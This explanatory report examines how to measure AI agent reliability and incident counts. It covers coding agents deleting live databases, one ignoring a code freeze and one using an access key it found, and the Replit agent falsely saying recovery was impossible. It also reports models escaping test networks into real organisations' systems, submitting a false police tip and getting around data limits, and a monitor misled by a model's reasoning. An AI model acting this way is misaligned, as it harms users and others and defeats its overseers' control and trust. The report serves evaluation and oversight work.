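More sensitive evaluations would have helped catch the drop caused by the instruction to write less. Anthropic had a broader set that revealed the drop soon after the company ran it, but it had not run that set before release. As for faster investigation, the company began looking into reports in early March and took more than a week to find the forgetting bug. In both years it gave users' reports much of the credit for finding the faults.

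Anthropic's promises in April 2026 were more specific. It said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude's instructions. Changes that might reduce intelligence would have a trial period and reach users gradually. The company also planned to give its AI code reviewer access to more of its code.

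The new rules for instructions address a fault Anthropic had, provided the evaluations contain enough tasks. Having staff use the public version would have helped less with the forgetting bug, because the display change hid the bug in that version too. A trial period would help if testers leave sessions idle, as customers do. Better code review could catch another bug like the forgetting bug, but two of the three changes were deliberate choices, as a Hacker News user pointed out. A reviewer that checks whether code does what its author intended will approve a bad decision if it is programmed correctly.

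Code review matters more now that AI writes most of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported in October that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and that one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Repeated reviews by similar models are not independent checks, because a model that overlooks a fault once may well overlook it again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), the team combines AI review with automated checks and asks for human approval depending on a change's risk. This process depends heavily on judging the risk correctly, and the change that made Claude forgetful had looked like a small saving on idle sessions.

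## AI agents that succeed once and fail on the next run

An AI agent takes actions with software tools, so when it fails, it can destroy things as well as give wrong answers. Developers usually judge an agent by the share of test tasks it completes in one run. That figure doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same tasks again, or how much damage it does when it fails. In July 2025 and again in April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database without being asked.

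### Two deleted databases

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who sell business software. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code from requests in plain English. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, he repeated the order many times, eleven of them in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and Lemkin's team had not realised that the app's test version shared a database with the live one. The agent then falsely claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The team recovered the data. The Stack's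 *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, which covers databases.

heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin later called the software a demo app, though the data was real, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported. Within days Replit began to give each app separate databases for testing and live use. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan without changing code, though SaaStr doubted that this would truly enforce a freeze.

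On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access key for Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, in an unrelated file and used the key to delete a storage volume, which took nine seconds.

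In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Jer Crane, wrote that Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's rules should each have prevented the deletion. Afterwards the agent quoted an order never to guess, which it admitted breaking, and a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the git rule did not cover deleting a volume at Railway, because git is a tool for storing versions of code. Crane had created the key to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete data.

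The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Railway then recovered the database. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane also says the data is back.

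Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, and in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane wrote that every Railway key has full powers. Abdelwahab disputes this, saying that customers could create narrower keys, although the setup process did not make the option obvious.

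Crane reports that Railway's chief executive first responded, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." The evaluations Abdelwahab describes test Railway's own AI assistant, so they would not cover an outside agent that finds a key and calls the API directly.

Neither Lemkin nor Crane could know how many other sessions with the same agents had ended safely, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often agents break their rules. Running the same agent on the same task many times shows how much its behaviour varies.

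### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents both solve 80% of the tasks in a test. Agent A always solves the same 80% and always fails the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task, each time it tries. A single run can't tell them apart, but five runs can:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
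| Tasks solved in at least one of five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Consistency score | 1 | 0.36 |

Agent B succeeds on 80% of runs, so it passes all five runs of a task only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), but it is still the better agent for some jobs. If someone can recognise a failure, one retry cuts B's failure rate from 20% to 4%, while Agent A will fail again on a task it has already failed. Taking the majority result of five runs would make B right about 94% of the time. Neither remedy helps once the agent has acted on a wrong result, for example by paying a refund or deleting a volume.

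The consistency score in the last row comes from Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who found that reliability had improved much less than capability. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, the variance of its results is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The researchers divide by that maximum and subtract the result from 1:

consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) ÷ 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

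They then average the score over all tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0, and Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that always fails scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, solved 20.5% of the tasks on one benchmark but scored 0.76 for consistency, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page.

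The researchers estimated p from only five runs of each task, which makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is because a few runs often agree by luck. If an agent's true consistency is c, its average score from five runs is c + (1 − c) ÷ 5. Agent B would therefore score about 0.49 instead of 0.36, and an agent that tossed a coin on every task would score 0.2 instead of 0.

The team's first formula had a different fault, giving zero to every task on which the runs disagreed, even if four of the five succeeded. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the team thanks four readers who spotted this and says the new formula is meant to describe the runs it observed. That is a reasonable aim, but a buyer wants to predict future runs. For Agent B, the old formula would have averaged 0.33, which happens to be closer to the true 0.36 than the new formula's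 0.49. Consistency figures from the study's earlier draft, which AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* introduced to a general audience, still use the old formula.

### How the Princeton team tested agents

The team presented the final study at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. It took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them with twelve scores:

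| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time, by similar steps and at similar cost? | Five runs of each task under the same conditions |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change slightly? | Reworded instructions, injected faults, and renamed or reformatted data |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
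| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | An AI model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each run |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or write code, and a program checks each short answer against a key. People typically get more than 90% right. The researchers also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds, and it passes if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

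The team set the models' randomness setting to zero where the provider allowed it, so most of the remaining variation came from sources such as server load. The team warns that this may make the agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use.

### Consistency

On the dashboard, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. The most accurate agent solved 80.0% of tasks and scored 0.85 for consistency. If its failures had been as random as Agent B's, it would have scored about 0.49, so it behaves more like Agent A. It would score 0.85 if it had a 50% chance of solving each of about a fifth of the tasks and always got the same result on the others.

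Toloka, which sells data and testing services for AI, found a similar pattern in its own repeated tests. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that the best model reliably completed only 52% of routine office tasks. Many failures repeated when the agent tried again, so retrying is less useful than it would be if failures were random. Models from rival companies also failed the same tasks in the same way. Toloka has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but the result fits the Princeton scores.

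Rabanser and colleagues also compared the steps agents took. In repeated runs, the agents used similar kinds of action, such as searching or editing a file, but in a different order. Scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. This difference matters to a company that has to audit an agent's work, even when the final result is right.

Resource use also varied. The resource score is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of resource use (money, time or calls to other software) divided by its average. The most accurate agent scored 0.74, which means a standard deviation of about 30% of the average. Resource use was least predictable on GAIA, where Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on the hardest questions.

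Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Consistency also varied by benchmark. Princeton's *Agent* page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency score, combining results, steps and costs, of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

### Reworded instructions and injected faults

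Each robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves 60% of tasks normally and 48% after a change scores 0.8.

To test how wording affects agents, the researchers had GPT-4o rephrase each instruction five ways without changing its meaning. Most of the study's results use versions that imitate hurried users, with typos and abbreviations, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?". Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the weakest agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy when requests were reworded. Newer models generally did a little better.

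Rewording the tasks hurt agents more on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent in τ-bench has a short list of possible actions, so it often makes the same booking change even when it slightly misreads the request. On GAIA, a misreading can send the agent searching for the wrong thing, and every later step builds on that mistake.

Most agents coped almost perfectly with software faults and with changes to the format of data, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than a rephrased request. The fault test was milder than it sounds, though. The team set faults to strike 20% of the agent's calls to other software, mostly timeouts and server errors. In the pseudocode that the researchers published, the test program itself then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. If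 the experiments followed it, the agent saw a fault only when all three retries failed:

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 0.02

At a fault rate of 2% per call, an agent that makes ten calls would encounter no faults in about four out of five tasks, so high scores on this test are weak evidence that agents recover well from failures. The researchers also say that their changes cover only some of what agents face in practice.

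### Confidence as a warning

An agent that can't avoid failing could still be useful if it warned the user. The researchers therefore asked each agent after every task how confident it was, and they checked two properties of the answers.

Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success. If an agent reports 90% confidence on a group of tasks but gets 55% of them right, it is overconfident by 35 points. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but most agents were still severely overconfident on τ-bench.

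Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, using the same AUC measure that researchers used for the sepsis alarms. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that were somewhat useful for choosing which results to trust. The most accurate agent on the dashboard has an overall discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than chance.

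The dashboard's predictability score combines the two properties. It is 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For the agent that always says 80%, this gives

1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84

The most accurate agent scored 0.81, less than it would have scored by stating its average success rate every time. The score also rises with accuracy, since an agent that is right 95% of the time would score about 0.95 by the same method. Some of the progress on this measure may therefore reflect better accuracy rather than better warnings.

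### Rule-breaking and its severity

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. On τ-bench, the rules prohibited changing bookings without permission, charging or refunding the wrong amount, failing to check a customer's identity, and being talked out of the airline's policy. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of tasks with an average severity of 0.70, so its score is 1 − 0.64 × 0.70 = 0.55.

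The newest models broke rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

The team leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters, but the safety score is also an average. An agent that destroyed a customer's data in one task out of 100 and otherwise behaved perfectly would score 0.99, the same as the most reliable agent on the dashboard, whose violations were few and mostly mild. A buyer who wants to avoid a deleted database needs to know how many serious violations occurred, and out of how many runs.

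### How small the gains were

The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

The size of the reliability gain depends partly on the scale. The least reliable agent solved 16.7% of tasks but still scored 0.69 for reliability, because it kept most of its low accuracy when conditions changed and often failed in the same way. The most reliable agent scored 0.87, which closes 58% of the distance between 0.69 and a perfect 1. The equivalent figure for accuracy between the same two agents is 70%. By this measure, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

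The dashboard does not show whether newer models have changed this, because in late November 2026 it still had no model released after May 2026. The team said it had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original version, the faults include incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks for their main results and compared them with the full set.

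Accuracy rose for all the agents once the faulty tasks were removed, and predictability and safety improved for almost all of them. An agent that solves a task correctly and confidently looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which is to be expected, since an agent that gives the same correct answer five times will fail all five times against a wrong key. Repeating a test therefore does not reveal a wrong answer key, and finding one requires someone to read the tasks.

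GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could find the answers without solving the tasks. Each task's answer was in a folder the agent could open. File paths also revealed the benchmark's name, and agents often went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The researchers closed off all three routes before the final version. They also repaired a fault that had made agents fail every task involving a spreadsheet.

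An earlier Princeton leaderboard had a similar leak. According to its *TAU-bench Airline* page, Princeton withdrew the results of one agent setup in December 2025 because the setup's instructions contained examples from the test. The team deserves credit for publishing these corrections. Companies that test their own agents privately may make the same mistakes, and outsiders would be unable to spot them.

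### Limits of the study

The two benchmarks cover little of what people ask agents to do, and neither involves managing a company's live software. The team used only one agent setup for each benchmark, and another might give different results, just as Claude behaved differently in Claude Code and through the API. GPT-4o, which judged the safety violations, can make mistakes, and the researchers want people to check such judgements in future work.

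The τ-bench sample is also very small. If an agent gets the same result every time, five runs of 26 tasks contain only 26 independent results. At 80% accuracy the margin of error is then about 15 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 26) ≈ 0.15

Small differences between two recent models on this benchmark could easily be due to chance. The general trend across 15 models is better supported than any comparison between models ranked next to each other.

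### Whether more capable agents will be reliable anyway

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth testing separately, even though a model capable enough never to fail would also be perfectly consistent. They say that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that developers keep creating harder ones. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as A and B do.

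Their dashboard supports the objection more than this reply does. The four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable, and they have four of the five highest scores for outcome consistency. Some of this follows from the formulas, since consistency must approach 1 as accuracy approaches 100%. But a buyer who knew only the accuracy figures would still have picked the four most reliable agents.

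Accuracy is a much worse guide to individual weaknesses. The most accurate of the 15 agents ties for the lowest discrimination score, so a person supervising it gets almost no help in deciding which results to check. This is a good reason to measure the dimensions separately, regardless of the overall score.

The researchers also accept that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless. They advise users to leave out measures that don't suit their purpose, and to demand more reliability from agents that do more on their own. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a good assistant to a programmer who reviews its work, but if it runs unattended, no one will catch its mistakes before they take effect.

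### Whether the tests would have caught the deletions

Rabanser and colleagues use the Replit deletion as an example and conclude that their kind of testing could have revealed the weakness before release. A severity analysis would show whether an agent takes irreversible actions, and rewording an order not to delete the database would show whether the agent still obeys it.

That is plausible if the agent broke the rule fairly often. If it did so once in 1,000 sessions, a test the size of their τ-bench run (26 tasks, five times each) would miss the problem about 88% of the time. The test would also have to include the right situation, such as a failed login with a powerful key in a nearby file, and neither benchmark contains anything like it.

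Crane argued instead that instructions to an agent are only advice, and that the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits. Replit and Railway both moved in that direction. An agent that can reach only a test database can't delete the live one, however inconsistent it is, and a 48-hour delay gives people time to notice a mistaken deletion. Such limits work best for actions that are easy to specify in advance and easy to reverse. They would do little to prevent the most common violation in the Princeton tests, a wrong charge or refund, because an airline's agent needs permission to make payments.

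## Failures that were never reported or counted

Lemkin and Crane found out quickly about their deleted databases because the data was gone. Many failures leave no such sign, and nobody records them unless someone looks for them. A company that knows of three failures may have had only three, or it may have checked only some of its records. In 2026 Anthropic published details of a search of its own records that show how much the number of known failures depends on looking for them.

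### How Anthropic searched its test records

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later.

AI companies test how well their models can hack by having them break into practice networks, which normally have no connection to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration left some of these networks connected. The company reviewed the transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did) of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude gained access to real organisations' systems.

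Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The incidents might all still be unknown if Anthropic hadn't searched for them.

Anthropic had many transcripts to review and wanted to publish quickly, so it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI model decides where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, whereas in July Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April.

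In September, Anthropic described a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. They included training records and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe.

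### Which records a search includes

How much a search like this proves depends on its coverage, the share of relevant records it includes, and its recall, the share of incidents in those records that it finds. A search with 90% coverage and 80% recall would find about 72% of all incidents if they were spread evenly through the records.

The July search missed the fourth incident because it left out some transcripts. Anthropic found the incident when it scanned those transcripts, so the incident was probably not hard to recognise. The wider search largely corrected this omission.

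Some incidents are missing from a company's own records. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported one from its testing of Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it would learn more from the institute while conducting its own investigation. Anthropic's count of four does not include this incident.

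Records can also be missing because nobody made them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 outside contractors exchanged around 133 million messages with Claude while its filters for biological weapons were not working. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The log of flagged messages from these contractors would have been empty whatever they had typed, so it was no evidence that the conversations had been harmless. The raw transcripts still existed, so the company could search them later.

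### How many incidents a search finds

The wider search found all four of the incidents that Anthropic already knew about. That sounds like a perfect score, but four is a small number to judge by. If a search has recall r, and finds or misses each incident independently, its chance of finding all four is r × r × r × r. The 95% lower bound is the recall at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

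r⁴ = 0.05

r ≈ 0.47

So a search that misses just over half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Better searches would do so more often:

| Recall | Chance of finding all four | Incidents missed for every four found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 0.4 |
| 70% | 24% | 1.7 |
| 47% | 5% | 4.5 |

Even this bound is probably too generous. The calculation treats the four incidents as a random sample of all those that happened, but Anthropic knew about them because earlier searches had found them, so they are probably among the easier ones to find. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and in each the instructions wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. Recall could be lower for an incident that looked different.

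Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching 50, marking them, putting them back and later catching another 50. If 10 of the second catch are marked, the first catch was about a fifth of all the fish, so the lake holds roughly 250. Applied to Anthropic's searches, the method gives a total of four incidents, because the second round of searching found every incident from the first and no new ones. But the method works only if a fish caught once is no more likely than the others to be caught again. Anthropic's searches all relied on AI models looking for similar signs, so a later search could easily miss the same incidents as an earlier one.

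Anthropic's tests show how much recall can depend on what the reviewing model reads. The company ran one of its monitoring systems, different from the one used for the search, over the transcript of the worst incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions, because Claude's written reasoning described the surroundings as simulated and the monitor treated this as true. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The wider search did find this incident, but a reviewer that relies on the account of the model it is checking will tend to miss incidents in which that account is wrong.

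Severe incidents are so rare that checking a random sample of the transcripts the first scan did not flag would tell Anthropic very little about the scan's recall. If people read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million unflagged transcripts and found no incidents, the upper limit under the rule of three would still be about 472,000 incidents among the rest. Reading a million and finding none would lower the limit only to about 1,400.

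Planting made-up incidents among the transcripts takes much less work. If the search found all 59 of 59 planted incidents, that would support a recall of at least 95%. However, people can only plant the kinds of incidents they have thought of, much as a scenario test covers only the situations that somebody included.

None of this makes it likely that Anthropic missed hundreds of severe incidents. A search of 481 million transcripts found nothing new, which is decent evidence against that and far better evidence than the July search provided, though it is weaker evidence that the total is exactly four.

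A failure rate requires the number of runs in which a failure was possible, as well as a complete count of failures. Six incident runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most of the 141,006 may never have had a working internet connection, which a model needs to reach a real company. If only one run in a hundred was connected, the rate among connected runs would be about one in 235. Anthropic's July account gives the number of runs in which Claude could have got online, but not the number in which the connection was open.

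### Lesser cases and the false tip in Philadelphia

The September count covered only incidents as severe as the first four. In October Anthropic reported less severe ones, found after it extended its review beyond hacking tests. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the company sorted them into four types, including running commands through basic software flaws, submitting forms without permission and getting around limits on data access. Some involved federal, state or local government websites. Anthropic said the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

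One such failure was a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page, it filled in and submitted the tip form. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never passed on to investigators.

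Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the company told the Philadelphia police on 7 October. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another 9 to report it. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

Nine days is arguably slow for a false statement in a murder case, though the company was also dealing with other agencies at the time. The 72 days are the larger problem. Anthropic began searching for incidents in July, five days after Claude sent the tip, but it was then looking at hacking tests, and this incident was not a hacking test.

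Lowering the threshold raises the count, which is not yet final. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is still reviewing transcripts from web-enabled tests, internal use and training, and will publish further cases. It also reports that Anthropic's new tools for detecting and blocking such actions stopped all the reported cases. This is the same kind of evidence as finding the four known incidents again. It shows that the tools work on failures Anthropic already knew about.

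### How incident databases are compiled

Outsiders can't search a company's transcripts, so they rely on public lists of incidents. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the best known one, the AI Incident Database, which covers events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors decide whether it qualifies and group articles about the same event into one numbered incident.

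The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), its entry on Anthropic's hacking tests, is based on a news article. An AI model wrote the explanation for classifying the event as an "incident", meaning harm has already happened, rather than a "hazard", meaning harm is only possible. The entry covers several intrusions. Counting the OECD's entries, Anthropic's incidents or the test runs involved gives three different totals for the same events.

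METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a hand-collected list of 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR adds new cases as it finds them. In 25 of the cases (57%), the agent both exceeded its task and was deceptive in some way. This does not mean that 57% of agents' failures involve deception, because METR was looking for agents that overstepped or deceived and did not include those that simply got something wrong.

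METR also notes that the agent did not take effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its records in any of the 44 cases. Applying the rule of three to that zero would be a mistake, because an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

A failure enters a database only if somebody notices it, somebody publishes it, and an editor or a program recognises it as an AI incident. Some failures are lost at each step, and the losses differ from product to product. The process also does not record how much people used the system.

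Suppose people use a famous chatbot 100 million times in a year and it fails seriously 1,000 times, while a little-known rival has 1 million uses and 100 serious failures. Journalists write about 2% of the famous chatbot's failures and 1% of the rival's. A database compiled from news reports then has 20 entries for the famous chatbot and one for the rival, although the famous chatbot's failure rate is a tenth of the rival's.

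Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. If the number of entries in an incident database doubles in a year, the cause could be worse systems, more use, or more press coverage of AI. Waymo's crash count can be turned into a rate only because the company publishes the miles its cars drive, and incident databases and medical device recalls include no comparable measure of use.

The databases still have other uses. A single well-documented entry disproves a claim that something never happens. Testers can also reproduce the situations described in the entries, as researchers did when they rebuilt past security incidents to find their causes. A public report can also prompt other companies to look for failures of their own. Anthropic began its July search because OpenAI had published an account of its own models' escape, and Anthropic then urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

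### What securities filings leave out

American securities law requires publicly traded companies to disclose material problems, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Their filings can therefore leave out AI failures that don't meet this standard.

A financial filing that reports no AI failures is poor evidence that a company's product is reliable. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous advice can be a grave failure without visibly affecting the finances of a company with billions of dollars in revenue. A company may also warn in general terms that its AI products can make errors without identifying any particular event.

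### What companies have to report

Reporting rules could make the record more complete, but the rules for AI developers mostly cover severe harm. On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its lesser cases, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. Ghaffary reports that the announcement came as the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's disclosures. A wrong medical answer or a flattering reply is not a security incident, so the requirement presumably does not cover most of the failures that customers encounter.

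California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An incident generally counts only if someone has died or been hurt, or if a catastrophic risk has materialised, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape control also counts if this raises the risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic's four intrusions would probably fall outside the definition, and the Philadelphia tip certainly would. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a reporting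 deadline of 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly, counting serious harm to property or the environment as well as deaths and injuries. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must report these incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives signatories between 2 and 15 days, depending on the type of harm. The Act also has reporting duties for makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems until at least December 2027.

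These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. The police heard about the Philadelphia tip 81 days after Claude sent it, yet Anthropic would have met a 15-day limit with six days to spare. A 72-hour limit would have shortened that delay by about six days.

Rules of this kind can also work against companies that search for failures, because a developer that never looks has nothing to report. A developer that goes through 481 million transcripts finds things that it must report and that newspapers will write about. Anthropic's disclosures brought it criticism from the police and attention from the White House. The company may still benefit from finding the faults first, since it could fix them and warn the people affected. But a customer comparing two developers by their number of published incidents would probably prefer the one that had not looked.

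## What a rigorous reliability case contains

A reliability case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is reliable enough for a stated use. It explains how the vendor looked for failures as well as how many it found. A customer needs both from each vendor to compare them fairly. Pan and colleagues recommend writing a reliability case before giving an AI system more autonomy. Their version has headings for the system's intended function, operating conditions, definition of failure, metrics, test data, monitoring, and the limits of the evidence.

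An invented example shows what a rigorous reliability case would contain. An online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's refund policy, and issues or refuses the refund. It handles 2,000 requests a day, and its vendor claims it makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

### The claim and its conditions

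The vendor's claim doesn't define a serious error or the requests it covers. In a reliability case, the vendor would name the model version, its instructions and the tools it can use. It would describe the requests, for example messages in English about orders under $500 from the past 90 days, and give the confidence level and the date of the tests. The shop would then know that a request in German falls outside the claim and should go to a person.

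The vendor's case should also include the share of requests that the agent completes alone, say 85%, because an agent that passed every request to staff would never pay a wrong refund.

NIST also starts with what an organisation wants to know. In August 2026 it published a draft called *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), and took comments until October. An assessment uses "Events" and "Tools" to collect data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the shop, an event might be a batch of staged refund requests, and a tool might be a program that compares payments with orders.

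Marks (2026), a risk consultant, points out in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that NIST's draft framework has no standard list of tests. Each organisation sets its objectives, designs and runs the assessment, and then questions the results. Marks would ask what the testers were trying to learn, why they chose their measurements, which assumptions affected the results, and what they didn't test. A shop could ask its vendor the same questions.

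### Failures graded by severity

The vendor has to decide which errors are serious before it sees any results, or it can move the line afterwards. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) uses four criteria to grade an agent's failures: how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could undo it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could notice the problem before it did harm. For the refund agent, the grades might look like this:

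| Grade | Examples | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Pays the wrong person, overpays by more than $100, or reveals another customer's details | 1 in 1,000 |
| Moderate | Overpays by $100 or less, or refuses a refund that the customer is owed | 1 in 100 |
| Minor | Records the wrong reason for a return | Counted, with no limit |

A wrongly refused refund ranks below a privacy breach because the customer can appeal the refusal, while the shop can't take back details that a stranger has read. Some shops might reasonably grade the refusal higher. It matters for the claim that the customer can see the grades and disagree with them.

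In their comment on another NIST draft, the Princeton University researchers asked the agency to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity along with the average, because an average can hide rare disasters.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

The next part of the case is a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways the agent could fail. For each possible failure, engineers record its likely cause, its effect, how they would notice it, and what would prevent or limit it. The method is decades old. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a US Department of Defense procedure from 1980 and a recent adaptation for machine learning.

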